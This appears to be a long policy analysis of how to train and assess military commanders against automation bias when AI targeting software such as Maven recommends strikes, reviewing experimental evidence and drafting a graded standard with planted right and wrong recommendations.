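Early exercises understandably measured speed, because the organisers wanted to know whether the technology worked at all and time is easy to measure. To score whether officers catch wrong recommendations, they would also have to know the correct answer to every case in advance and log each officer's response. The Air Force did the harder of these two tasks in DASH when it judged which solutions were valid.

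### What is missing

The published American targeting courses, the Marine Corps order and the reported exercise results lack the following:

1. A lesson on judging advice from AI in a targeting course, with questions on it in an examination that students must pass.
2. A graded task that mixes right and wrong machine recommendations, so that a student can fail by accepting bad ones or by rejecting good ones.
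3. A graded task in which the software should raise an alert but does not.
4. A rule that the officer who approves strikes, whatever his or her rank, must pass such tasks.
5. A date by which that officer must pass them again, and a consequence for missing it.
6. Exercise results that give the share of wrong recommendations people rejected and the share of right ones they accepted.
7. A version of the test that allies recognise, as they do for collateral damage estimates and the control of air strikes.

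## Whether training reduces automation bias

Adding lessons and graded tasks to these courses is worthwhile only if training changes how people treat a machine's advice. A force could teach officers about automation bias, explain how the software works, let them experience its failures, or drill them in checking its output by other means. Researchers have tested all four methods to some extent, but mostly on students and doctors.

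### Telling people about the bias

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which students flew a simulated aircraft. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and indicated which button to press. Skitka warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

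The first experiment had 80 students, half of whom used the aid. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although checking the gauges or map would have exposed the mistake. The general warning did not prevent these errors. The aid was still useful, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

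In the second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three sets of instructions. The experiment had equal numbers of pairs and students working alone.

| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, and people with such aids tend to make omission and commission errors, which they can avoid in certain ways | 2.59 (43%) |

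Students who heard the lesson on the bias, along with an order to check, made about a third fewer commission errors than students given the usual instructions. The lesson itself accounts for a smaller drop, from 3.31 to 2.59 errors, or about a fifth. The order alone made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen.

The lesson did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the crews. This is likely because a wrong instruction gives a student something to check at a particular moment, whereas when the aid is silent, the student has to remember to look while busy with the joystick. A lecture on automation bias might therefore not have helped the Central Command staff who, before the Minab strike, reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

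More recent results on warnings are mixed. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with almost 20,000 participants. In one, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people choose between job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and participants who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. But when Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists positive or negative information about AI before they read mammograms, the information made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Warning people about errors in the task at hand may help more than making them sceptical of AI in general, though the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

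Unlike commanders, the students in Skitka's study also had gauges that were always right and always in view. A commander who doubts that a site is a fuel depot has to request a recent image and wait for it.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Skitka's results are consistent with this, since students who had the lesson still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. But training may still make such errors less common. A one-third cut in commission errors would be worth having, as long as the force did not treat the course as its main protection.

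### Accountability and second reviewers

Armed forces also expect personal responsibility to make officers careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Kupfer and colleagues, however, found that stressing people's responsibility for a hiring decision did not make them check the AI more. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy, but they reviewed only work published since 2015, which excludes the 2000 experiment.

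Expecting to justify a decision may change behaviour more than being told that the decision is one's own, which would reconcile the findings. Commanders already know that they are responsible for a strike, but an inquiry may take years. An instructor could hold officers accountable much sooner by asking them to explain each decision at the end of an exercise.

In Skitka's experiment, the 48 pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the 48 students working alone, with or without the lesson on the bias. The co-pilots were responsible for monitoring the same display but also had 75 multiplication problems to do, much as a staff officer has other work. Unlike the pairs, members of a targeting board may bring separate evidence and expertise. But if they all look at the same Maven output, this experiment gives little reason to expect the extra reviewers to catch its mistakes.

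### Teaching how the system works

General courses on AI, like the one the Marine Corps now requires, rest on the assumption that people who understand the technology will use it more carefully. The best recent evidence on this comes from a trial with doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received faulty advice from a chatbot with physicians who received sound advice. All 44 had completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. Those whose advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

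The trial does not measure the effect of the 20 hours of training, because every participant had taken the programme. Without it, the physicians might have done worse. The trial also compared bad advice with error-free advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice. But bad advice still harmed the work of qualified professionals who had about 27 times as much instruction as the Marine Corps requires, so a 45-minute course is unlikely to make an officer immune to automation bias.

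*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a change to the screen instead. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. A randomly assigned group also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the physicians' training had left room for improvement.

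The score combines the faulty cases with the sound ones, so Qazi and colleagues may have helped physicians reject bad advice, make better use of good advice, or both. A similar traffic light in a targeting system might help when models classify an ambiguous image differently. It would have been less useful at Minab, where several models using the same outdated database could all have rated the target green.

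A person can know how often a machine fails without recognising when it is failing. On average, the students in Skitka's first experiment thought that the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. An officer in an examination could likewise estimate Maven's accuracy cautiously and later accept a bad recommendation from it.

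Knowledge of the subject may protect people better than knowledge of AI. In a 2022 experiment by Dikmen and Burns with 40 university students, those who received information about lending relied less on an AI system's wrong predictions about loans. Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that, among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds with an AI system, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with its false recommendations. The second result could reflect the kind of person who seeks out such training. Still, both results fit the West Point experiment, in which a background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. For a commander, the equivalent subjects would be how target records go out of date, what a satellite image can and cannot establish, and how military and civilian buildings come to share a site.

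*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then did an exercise in a web application with a built-in chatbot. An exercise like this lets instructors show students a wrong chatbot answer instead of only describing one in a lecture.

### Letting trainees experience failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the clearest test of this approach, an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. In a four-hour session, they learned to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use an automated aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs.

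All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check the system themselves. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the researchers gave feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure the students noticed. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard the warning also missed it, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid fail in training.

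The effect is large, but the groups were tiny, and the percentages represent eight students out of ten and two out of 11. The difference had also disappeared by the time the aid missed another fault, when 22 per cent of the warned group and 18 per cent of the experienced group failed to notice. The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss what exposure in training had already taught the other group.

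In the simulation, a missed fault soon produced an abnormal reading. A targeting staff may not discover for months that software failed to flag an old record, or ever, if nobody investigates the strike. Officers are therefore less likely to learn from such failures on the job than these students were in the simulation, so it is more important that they experience some in training.

The students' caution applied only to the kind of failure they had experienced. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues compare this with a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which trainees had experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when it was silent. A course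 that shows officers only false detections may therefore leave them as likely as before to trust the lack of an alert.

Looking at the evidence did not always help either. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had typically checked 89 per cent of the relevant data on earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at everything they needed to refute it, so an instructor who sees an officer open the right images cannot assume that the officer has understood them.

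Seeing a system fail may also make people reject its good advice. In a study included in Romeo and Conti's review, Nourani and colleagues (2022) varied whether 116 people first saw an intelligent system's strengths or its weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Showing trainees only mistakes could therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion. Feedback on how well people calibrate their trust does not seem to solve the problem, since Tatasciore and Loft (2025) found that it did not help 160 students managing simulated uncrewed vehicles.

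Among Bahner's students, those who had experienced misses checked correct diagnoses as much as the others did. But while the system was running normally, they called up information 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others, an increase of about a third. This caused little trouble in the simulation, but the same increase in a headquarters would take up staff time that commanders bought Maven to save.

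The experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts, because participants were tested in the same session as the training. Officers would need it to last for months. Lyell and Coiera found that a system's consistent accuracy encourages automation bias, which suggests the effect would fade, but this is an inference, and neither source measured the rate.

### Drilling independent checks

Ordering students to verify did not work in Skitka's study, but those students never practised a particular way of checking. Researchers have had more success with procedures that make people think before they can use the machine's answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

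Together, these procedures reduced reliance on wrong recommendations compared with giving people the AI's answer and an explanation. When the AI was right, both approaches produced similar results. This is some of the best evidence that a measure can reduce automation bias without losing the benefits of good advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But participants found the procedures more demanding and preferred the simpler systems, so officers under pressure may look for ways around the procedures.

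The timing of an AI's advice can also matter. In experiments with 80 and 160 participants, Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to agree with an AI's wrong assessment of a defendant's guilt if they saw it before forming their own view. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that showing 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists the AI's answer first improved their overall accuracy but also increased the AI's influence when it was wrong. When the doctors judged first, some stuck to their initial opinion, and others became too trusting after the AI agreed with them.

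All these procedures depended on the experimenter controlling what people saw and when. A drill has to produce a habit that officers keep when the screen doesn't enforce it, and the experiments did not test that. Time pressure may also stop the procedures from working. In a study of 40 people, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that the AI's suggestion influenced participants more when they had less time to make a final decision.

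Commanders who receive only a short brief cannot judge a fuel depot for themselves before seeing the recommendation. They can still decide, before reading the brief, what evidence they would need to approve a target near homes, and then look for it. This would preserve the useful part of deciding first, which is having a standard chosen independently of the recommendation.

Research with naval officers offers some support for this idea. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy funded a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Three of its researchers, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, reported in 1998 on a method that taught officers to look for gaps and conflicts in their assessment of an approaching contact, and then to consider other explanations. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternatives than untrained officers.

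The study's participants and task resemble air defence much more closely than students choosing ingredients do. But the training addressed hasty judgements in general, not specifically machine advice, and the researchers did not follow the officers through months of routine duty. The results give a force a reason to try such drills on Maven recommendations, though they do not show how many wrong recommendations officers would catch.

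### Patriot and Aegis

Drills can also teach people to trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army trained crews for the Patriot air defence system with how the US Navy trained crews for Aegis. Both systems have automatic modes and modes in which a person must approve the shot.

The Patriot air defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft and its crews shot them down, killing three people. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required an operator's approval to fire, and the operator approved an attack on a wrongly identified target.

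Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics also blamed the training, which they said relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. According to research that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite, operators became biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War probably strengthened that trust.

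The Navy emphasized human decisions more. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned crews that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty and advised them to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate. It also called their training "a never-ending process".

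Under the same manual, crews had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct response. A sailor could therefore distrust the equipment, as the manual advised, and still fire at a civilian aircraft. The crew of the *Vincennes* made its fatal mistake while Aegis was supplying correct data. The manual appeared three years later, so it cannot show what the crew had learned beforehand.

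Navy and Army crews were not randomly assigned to their training and differed in other ways, so comparing them does not establish that Navy training prevents automation bias or that Army training causes it. Patriot crews fought from the ground and prepared mainly for ballistic missiles, whereas Aegis crews fought from ships. Their displays, software, staffing and rules also differed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and attributed the incidents to a series of human and machine failures. It criticised the system's displays, software and protocols, as well as the philosophy behind its operation.

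The amount of friendly traffic mattered too. The board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements in the main phase of the 2003 war. As in the fuel depot example, genuine targets were so rare that even a small rate of misclassification could produce dangerous false alarms. A better-trained Aegis crew might also have shot down a friendly aircraft if it had faced the same traffic and the same faulty classifications. With so few incidents, a difference in the number of accidents could easily be due to chance.

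The Patriot case makes it plausible that drills for speed can worsen automation bias, because officials and researchers found signs in how crews operated that they trusted the system too much. It is much weaker evidence that the Navy's qualifications reduced the bias, since nobody has compared how often qualified and unqualified Aegis crews accept wrong machine advice.

### Which training has the strongest support

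On present evidence, exposure to failures is the most promising way to reduce omission errors, but the training has to include the failures officers may meet. The main evidence is one small experiment that tested people immediately after training, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. For commission errors, a larger experiment supports the lesson on automation bias, although it was also short and used students. There is good evidence for making people decide before they see the advice when a procedure enforces it, but little when they are only trained to do so. The case for general AI literacy is the weakest because the trials of AI-trained physicians did not compare them with untrained ones.

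Studies that measure only responses to wrong advice can also make training look better than it is. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, six of them wrong. At the rates in Skitka's second experiment, the lesson would cut the wrong recommendations officers accept from 3.8 to 2.6. If it also made them reject two per cent of the 94 correct ones, they would lose about 1.9 good recommendations, more than the number of errors the lesson prevented. Skitka did not report how the lesson affected responses to correct instructions.

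A commander might still prefer that result, because striking a school is far worse than delaying an attack on a fuel depot. But the right balance depends on the target, and in air defence a wrongly rejected warning can also kill people. To justify a course for commanders, a force would need to compare officers who took it with similar officers who did not, count both kinds of mistake, and retest both groups months later.

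## How to write a standard a commander can be trained to

To compare trained commanders with untrained ones, a force first has to write down what a trained commander does. The U.S. Army's form for this is the training and evaluation outline, which specifies a task, the conditions for performing it and the standards for success, according to the Army's *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025). Some outlines cover collective tasks, which a unit performs together, and others cover individual tasks, as a standard for commanders would.

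### Task, conditions and standards

The U.S. Army's *Training and Evaluation Outline Report* for the task "Conduct the Targeting Process" covers brigades and larger formations. Under the task's conditions, the unit has an order, its people and equipment, and contact with higher headquarters, while an enemy contests it on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The unit should perform the task some of the time with degraded networks. To meet the standard, it must match its capabilities to enemy targets to achieve the commander's objectives, following the Army's targeting manual, its own procedures and a set timeline.

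An evaluator marks each step on a list "go", "no-go" or not applicable. An asterisk indicates a leader's step, and a plus sign indicates a critical one. A unit that fails even one critical step cannot receive the top rating.

The first step, which is both critical and a leader's step, covers the commander's responsibilities in nine parts, including issuing targeting guidance, chairing the targeting board or appointing someone to do so, and approving the list of high-payoff targets. An evaluator can see whether a commander has done these things. But no part requires the commander to question a recommendation, so a commander could complete all nine and still approve a list that includes a school.

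The outline is more specific about the staff. When intelligence officers recommend a target, their report must state the type of sensor, the time it acquired the target, the likely error in the location and how long the target is expected to stay. The Army therefore already requires its staff to supply the source and age of the data, and a standard could require commanders to ask for both.

Using the form still requires judgement. The U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* explains that an outline does not specify how to carry out a step, and that leaders often have to rely on doctrine, unit procedures and experience to decide whether a unit has completed it. Two evaluators will nearly always agree on whether a commander asked when an image was taken, but they may disagree on whether the commander "understood the situation".

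### Why awareness cannot be graded

"Be aware of automation bias" would fail as a standard because an evaluator cannot observe awareness, and asking a commander to define the term would test only memory. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend training operators and commanders to be aware of how these systems fail, and having operators review each AI-generated target "carefully" at every stage. These are sensible policy aims, but an evaluator would need to know what a careful review includes.

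A draft outline for Maven users, *Training and Evaluation Outlines (T&EO)* (2026), has the same weakness. It carries the name of U.S. Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF) but is described in its own text as unofficial, and it is unclear whether any unit has used it. In one task, the trainee asks a language model a question and has five minutes to decide whether the answer is "reasonable or suspect". The only critical measure is whether the trainee states that AI outputs need human verification, so a trainee who spotted a false answer but left out this warning would fail. Another measure is whether the trainee names one limitation of AI, such as a tendency to invent facts. None of the five measures scores whether the trainee judged the answer correctly, so a trainee could pass by giving the warning even after believing a false answer.

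A more advanced task in the same draft is a better model. The trainee opens a diagram showing where a dataset came from and has five minutes to name every source. Missing one is a no-go. The evaluator knows the right answer beforehand, and the trainee cannot pass by repeating a slogan.

### Four acts an evaluator can observe

A standard could require four actions of a commander instead of awareness of automation bias. The commander would state a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, name the source and age of the data, obtain one check that does not depend on the AI, and record the reason for accepting the recommendation.

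The first act draws on the experiments in which people had to decide before seeing the advice. A commander who has only a brief would say what evidence would justify the strike. An evaluator can record whether the commander did this before or after seeing the software's label and score.

Asking about the age of the data might have helped most at Minab. The commander should ask this separately about the data on the target's identity and the data on nearby civilians, because the two may come from different sources. For example, the video of a vehicle may be four minutes old while the map of the surrounding houses is a day old.

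The fuel depot example shows the value of an independent check. When the software marked a site, the odds that it was a depot were 18 to 49, a 27 per cent chance. Suppose an analyst who has not seen the mark examines the raw image, and recognises 90 per cent of real depots but mistakes 10 per cent of other sites for depots. A "yes" from this analyst multiplies the odds by nine, to 162 to 49, a 77 per cent chance. A "no" divides them by nine, which leaves a 4 per cent chance. But if the analyst has seen the mark and always agrees with it, a "yes" adds no information and the chance stays at 27 per cent.

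This calculation assumes that the analyst and the software make unrelated mistakes. If both are likely to mistake a dairy's tanks for fuel tanks, the second opinion adds less. A different kind of evidence, such as a record of which lorries visit the site, would be a better check than another look at the same picture.

The recorded reason should name evidence that another officer could examine, such as "Video from 02.41 shows a launch tube." A reason such as "Confidence 0.94" does not qualify, because it only repeats the machine's advice.

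A commander can perform all four acts and still make the wrong decision, so a standard also has to grade the decision itself.

### How pilots and intelligence analysts are assessed

Airlines faced a similar problem when they wanted to grade captains on judgement as well as flying. In the late 1990s, European researchers developed NOTECHS, which divides pilots' non-technical skills into cooperation, leadership, situation awareness and decision-making. The four categories contain 15 elements, each with examples of good and poor behaviour. The International Civil Aviation Organization later adopted its own list of observable behaviours. It includes validating the accuracy of information and checking for gross errors, which is close to what a commander should do with a machine's recommendation.

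In a test reported by Rhona Flin and colleagues in 2003, 105 instructors from 14 airlines used NOTECHS to rate eight filmed scenarios. About 80 per cent of the instructors rated consistently, and on average their scores were within one point of a reference score set by experts. That is encouraging, but on a five-point scale, a one-point difference could decide whether a pilot passed.

American intelligence agencies wrote standards for judgement after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. A targeting standard could include all four requirements.

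However, assessors using these criteria often disagree. In 2019, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use a scoring guide based on the directive to rate 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings had poor reliability even though the raters were trained. Averages across several raters were much more reliable, and the researchers advised using at least three raters.

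The two cases suggest that the number of evaluators should depend on what they are grading. One is probably enough to mark whether the commander named the sensor. If the standard also grades how well the commander weighed alternatives, a force should use at least three, which would be expensive when the commander is a general and the evaluators need comparable experience.

### The Australian matrix

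The article in The Cove proposes that Australia's defence department publish a matrix of standards with three dimensions. The first is the phase of targeting: surveillance, target development, acquisition, engagement or assessment of effects. The second is the tempo: deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive. The third is the role of the AI, which may support a decision, recommend an action, or recommend an action and carry it out.

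The matrix has 45 combinations, each meant to have its own procedural standard. A staff using AI to study a fuel depot over several weeks would be in one cell, and a commander with 90 seconds to act on a recommendation to hit a missile launcher would be in another. Separate standards answer the objection that no single rule can suit every strike. However, the article only gives a way to organise the standards and leaves the cells empty.

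Writing and teaching 45 standards would be a large job. A force could start with the cells in which AI recommends a target and the commander has minutes to decide, since an error there is likely and hard to correct. It would also need to add the danger to civilians, which is not one of the three dimensions, because a launcher in a desert and one beside a clinic could fall in the same cell but need different checks.

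### The five unit procedures

The Cove also offers five procedures that units could try before the doctrine is ready. In one, the spoken confidence check, the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about the data's origin. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. The check would reveal a missing item, but a commander can repeat "0.94" without knowing what it measures. Adding the date of the latest image would make the exchange more useful.

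The bias flag marks recommendations from a model that an ally supplied, that was recently updated, or whose training data has an unknown origin. It changes which records the unit must keep and can trigger a review, but it does not stop the strike. The flag would help when a vendor replaces the model but keeps the same interface. If an ally supplies all the software, though, every recommendation will carry the flag and officers may stop noticing it.

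Under the second-authority rule, another officer must approve AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold, such as a level of expected civilian harm. Skitka's experiment with pairs suggests that a second approval may add little unless the second officer has to examine other evidence.

The legal officer's script has five questions. The first is whether the target is lawful based on verification the force holds "independent of the AI", which makes it the most useful against automation bias. The others cover expected civilian harm, the origin of the data, Australia's rules of engagement, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. In the article's scenario, the legal officer has 30 seconds, or six seconds a question, which is only enough time to report answers the staff already have.

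The last procedure is a review after an AI-derived strike. The unit records the model, its confidence, the checks and any flags, and a higher headquarters looks for patterns across units. Because only a strike triggers the review, it would miss good recommendations that commanders rejected and targets the software failed to mark. Units could also log a sample of both.

### Audits, red teams and command records

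Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to teach three further practices. Narrative audits would put a commander's reasoning on record and make the commander accountable for that record. Cognitive red-teaming would get officers used to challenging one another's conclusions. "Bias-logged" command records would keep decisions open to inspection, and a non-digital fallback would let the staff continue if the system failed.

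Others make overlapping proposals. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves an AI-generated target, and preserving logs and the model's written reasoning. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for after-action reports, human verification of lethal actions, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Naming an accountable person adds almost no delay, but it does more to establish who is responsible for a mistake than to help that person catch it.

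The table below gives the error each procedure could catch. The times are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Procedure | Error it could catch | Time added before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken confidence check | Acting on a recommendation with no known source | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Bias flag | Trusting a changed or unfamiliar model as if it were the old one | A few seconds, if staff set the flag earlier |
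| Second authority | Acting on a wrong recommendation, if the second officer has other evidence | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Legal officer's questions | Approving a target that only the AI has identified | 30 to 60 seconds |
| Review after the strike | The same fault recurring in later strikes | None, but an hour or more afterwards |
| Narrative audit | Acceptance without a reason | 1 to 2 minutes to write the reasoning |
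| Red-teaming | A shared assumption, including that silence means safety | 5 minutes for one target, hours for a list |
| Logged command record | A habit of accepting or rejecting nearly everything | 15 to 30 seconds |

Most of these procedures begin when a recommendation arrives, but software may drop options before a commander sees them. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap." A standard for approving one recommendation would not normally expose the missing options, but a red team could ask what the software left out.

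### An illustrative standard for dynamic targeting

The following draft puts the four acts into the Army's format. It is an unofficial illustration, and a force would have to test it before using it.

Task: Decide whether to approve a target that an AI system has recommended at short notice.

Under the standard's conditions, the commander has authority to approve the strike and has an intelligence officer, an operations officer and a legal adviser. The evaluator presents several cases and allows ten minutes for each. Some of the system's recommendations are right and some are wrong, and in some cases the system fails to flag a danger. The commander does not know which cases are which. At least one source of evidence is independent of the system.

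Standard: The commander approves, rejects or defers each target within the time limit and completes every critical step (+) without prompting.

| Step | Go | No-go |
|---|---|---|
| + 1. State the evidence needed before seeing the system's label and score | Names evidence about the target's identity and about civilians nearby | Looks at the label first, or names no evidence |
| + 2. Name the source and age of the data | Gives both for the identification and for the check on civilians, or orders a new check if they are unknown | Gives only the confidence score |
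| + 3. Obtain one check independent of the AI | Gets a report from a person or sensor that has not used the system's label | Asks somebody to confirm the label, or opens another display of the same data |
| + 4. Name a danger that the system would not flag | Names one and has somebody look for it | Treats the lack of an alert as clearance |
| + 5. Decide | Makes a decision that fits the evidence | Approves a target that the evidence contradicts, or refuses a well-supported one because software proposed it |
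| 6. Record the reason | Names the deciding evidence in one sentence | Writes "system recommended" or the score alone |

If waiting for step 3 would expose people to an imminent attack, the commander may decide without it but must say so aloud and record why.

Suppose the staff report a possible target on a coastal road. The commander takes 20 seconds to ask for video less than ten minutes old that shows a launch tube, and for a current view of the road on both sides. The operator then shows the system's label, "missile launcher", with a score of 0.94. The intelligence officer takes another 20 seconds to explain that the video is four minutes old but the information about civilians is from the previous evening.

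The commander asks a second analyst, who has not seen the label, to describe the vehicle. After 90 seconds, the analyst reports a lorry carrying a length of pipe. Meanwhile, the operations officer checks the roadside, which the system does not monitor for crowds, and finds people waiting at a bus stop. The commander defers the strike, asks for another drone pass and takes 20 seconds to record that the second analyst saw no launch tube. The whole process takes two and a half minutes.

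If the analyst had seen a launch tube and the road had been clear, the commander could have approved the strike in the same time. A commander who deferred anyway, only because they distrusted the software, would fail step 5.

The draft would not fit the Australian scenario, in which the commander has 90 seconds. The staff would have to find out how old the data is and get the independent check before calling the commander, who would then ask for the results. A force would need a separate standard for that cell of the matrix, and another for the staff.

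### Ritual, delay and blanket refusal

People can complete a procedure without thinking about it. On 31 August 1988, the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 ran a checklist before taking off from Dallas. One pilot called out the flaps item and another gave the correct response, but the crew had not extended the flaps. The aircraft crashed and 14 people died. The spoken confidence check is also a call and response, so it could fail in the same way.

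The evidence on surgical safety checklists is mixed. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after the hospitals introduced a checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario did the same under a government requirement, David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that the rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. One explanation is that some Ontario staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

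Reliable AI could make the problem worse. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, warns that people's attention may wane when their job is to monitor displays. A commander who has heard 200 satisfactory answers may not listen closely to the next one. An officer can recite "verified" from memory, so the best protection is to ask for something that changes from case to case, such as what an analyst found in a new image. Evaluators should also include cases in which the right response to a step is "unknown".

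Delay is a more serious problem. At two and a half minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 42 hours, so one commander could not apply the draft standard to every strike on a day like the first day of the Iran war. Five officers with delegated authority could do it in a little over eight hours each. For a deliberate list, a commander could save time by setting a single rule, like the one on recent images suggested for Minab, and having the staff report the exceptions.

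Some strikes cannot wait even two minutes, and the draft makes an exception for them. But officers under pressure may call every target urgent. A headquarters could watch for this by tracking how often commanders use the exception. If they use it for one target in 50, it is probably working as intended, but if they use it for half, the force has either set the wrong time limit or stopped applying the standard.

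The standard could also teach commanders that refusing is the safe way to pass. An officer who rejected every recommendation, or delayed until the target drove away, would never approve a wrong one. The Cove reminds officers that they "can say no", which is important when an ally's staff are waiting for an answer, but commanders also need to train on cases in which they should say yes. The draft therefore includes correct recommendations and treats an unsupported refusal as a no-go.

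### Who could issue the standard

A unit could start by adding the steps to its own operating procedures, as The Cove suggests. That needs no change in doctrine, but each unit might choose different steps, so an officer who moved to another headquarters might have to learn new ones.

An armed service could publish the standard for its own officers. The U.S. Army has the organisations responsible for each subject write outlines based on Army doctrine. A standard for all the services could have its steps published in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which writes procedures that the services share. The Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force each issue the manual under their own number. Its distribution is restricted, so a standard that appeared only there would not be public.

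The Joint Chiefs of Staff could add the task to their *Universal Joint Task List*, the official catalogue of tasks for joint planning, training and readiness reports. Each entry describes what an organisation must do and cites a joint publication as its main source, so the joint targeting doctrine would ideally describe the commander's checks before the task is added.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) describes several ways to change that doctrine. A full revision nominally takes 300 days. Reviewers spend 28 days on a plan that sets the scope, and a team then has 90 days to write the draft. The services, combatant commands and other members of the doctrine community then have about 120 days to comment and settle their disagreements. A revision that began in early December 2026 would finish around the start of October 2027.

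A limited change takes about 100 days and can update a procedure or add an appendix. This looks like the best route for a one-page standard, particularly because the Pentagon approved a new version of the targeting doctrine only in April. A general, an admiral or a civilian of equivalent rank can also request an urgent change, for instance to warn of a limitation that harms operations. The steps add up to about six weeks. An urgent change would suit a warning about a known fault in Maven better than a new test for commanders, which needs trials first.

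The Joint Chiefs could instead publish a joint doctrine note, which normally takes about 100 days. A note is not authoritative, so it could not require a general to take a test, but it would let several commands try the same draft. The doctrine staff review each note every year and can move its contents into a full publication.

A standard could be published without revealing how Maven works or which test cases an evaluator uses. The U.S. Army has already approved the public release of its outline for the targeting process and allows instructors to teach it to military students from all approved countries. If the standard were released on the same terms, an Australian commander could read the steps that an American counterpart must complete.

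## Exercises with planted errors and how to score them

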